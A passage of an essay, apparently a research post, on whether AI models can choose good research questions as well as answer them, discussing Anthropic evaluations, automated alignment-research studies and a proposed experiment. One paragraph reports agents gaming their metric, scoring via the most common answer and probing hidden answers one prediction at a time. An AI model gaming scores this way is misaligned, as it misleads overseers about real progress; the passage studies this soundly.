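A footnote reports that the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in a control set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. This suggests that the judge, itself a Claude, wasn't simply favouring other Claudes, since it would then have preferred their suggestions in both sets. The result also makes the 64% look much less impressive. If Mythos Preview would win 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, it would beat researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of their moves were weak.

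The control set has its own bias, because it was made by picking moves that turned out well, which leaves the model little room to suggest better ones. A fairer test would draw moments at random. Seeing how things ended may also bias the judge's scores, since a suggestion can look good because it resembles what happened to work.

The test mostly measures how well a model answers a question that someone has already chosen. The researcher had decided that the crash was worth investigating, and the model suggested what to check. But choosing questions also includes deciding when to drop one line of work for another, so the test comes closer to measuring taste than a coding benchmark does.

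In another of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. We can't tell from this whether execution is growing faster than judgement, where the score rose from 51% to 64%, because a percentage of wins has an upper limit and a speed-up has no obvious one. Anthropic has a score for each ability, but no common scale and too few models to tell whether the abilities are separate.

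### When people choose the problem and the measure

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an alignment project in which AI agents did far better than two human researchers. People often take this result as a sign that only the choice of problem remains for humans. Nine agents based on Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how a weak model can supervise a strong one, sharing their findings through a forum. The team had chosen this problem partly because success could be scored automatically.

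The agents worked faster and reached a better final score when each started with a different broad direction. When they chose for themselves, most of them soon drifted towards a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own outputs. The benefit may have come from spreading the agents out, which assigning directions at random could also have done, so the result doesn't necessarily show that the agents were good at doing research and bad at choosing what to do. The comparison also involved only one team of agents in each condition.

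The human researchers' judgement wasn't especially good either. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail. They also question whether automated researchers need taste, if taste only means picking directions that end up working, since trying many different things might do just as well.

How much good taste in choosing questions matters depends on how many attempts a team can make. Suppose one idea in twenty works, but one in ten works among those chosen by a researcher with good taste. With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 23% without taste and 41% with it. With a hundred attempts, it is over 99% either way. Many varied attempts can therefore replace taste when each takes little time and effort and a reliable score identifies the successes, but not when each takes a year or nobody can tell which succeeded.

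*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* later tested human direction more directly by comparing AI agents with 28 human researchers on known alignment failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the humans supplied 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

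To test whether people could point the agents in a good direction, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Agents in both groups had access to the same survey of earlier research, so a human idea may have added little that they didn't already know. So for a well-studied problem with a good score, agents don't seem to need help choosing an initial approach.

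None of this tests whether the agents could have chosen the problems. People picked the ten failures, inspected the candidate benchmarks by hand, and looked for models that still had plenty of room to improve. Chen and colleagues found that when agents worked to improve scores on only one benchmark, the results didn't generalise. So the agents succeeded partly because people had chosen several good measures.

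The first team's experience shows why that choice matters. On a set of maths problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the problem the team cared about. In another case, they worked out some of the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Their study shows that agents can be excellent at answering a question when people supply the measure, but it doesn't show whether they would be worse at choosing a question, because nobody asked them to.

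### Swapping choosers and answerers

In a test of whether choosing and answering questions are separate abilities, each person or model would answer questions that others chose as well as their own. For example, researchers A and B could each choose a question and answer both, and a panel could score how useful the answers are.

| | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|
| A's question | 4 | 8 |
| B's question | 2 | 4 |

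A's question leads to answers twice as useful as B's question does, whoever does the work, and B's work is twice as useful as A's on either question. A is therefore better at choosing questions, and B is better at answering them. If each had worked only on their own question, both would have scored 4, and the scores would not have shown this difference. Sinatra and colleagues' *Q* likewise doesn't separate the two abilities.

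One pair with one question each would prove little, since A may have been lucky. But a laboratory could have a dozen AI models each choose ten questions from the same long list, then have every model answer all the chosen questions. Some of the models would need to have similar general ability, so that a few strong ones didn't come top at everything. If the best choosers were often not the best answerers, and the result held up with a second list, that would be good evidence that choosing and answering are separate abilities.

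Researchers have tried parts of this design. Jaffe and Sherburn held constant the agent that carries out experiments, but they also held the problems constant. The experiment that randomly assigned people to carry out human and AI ideas didn't test how well the people who had the ideas would have carried them out. Combining the two approaches would take fairly few resources for small experiments. Scoring how useful an answer is would be the hard part, because much of alignment has no agreed method for it.

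The results might also be less clear-cut than the table, since A's questions might go best when A answers them and B's when B does. Part of the skill of choosing would then be knowing what you are good at, which a score for the question alone would not measure. Laboratories that use one AI model to choose questions and another to answer them would need to tell the first what the second can do.
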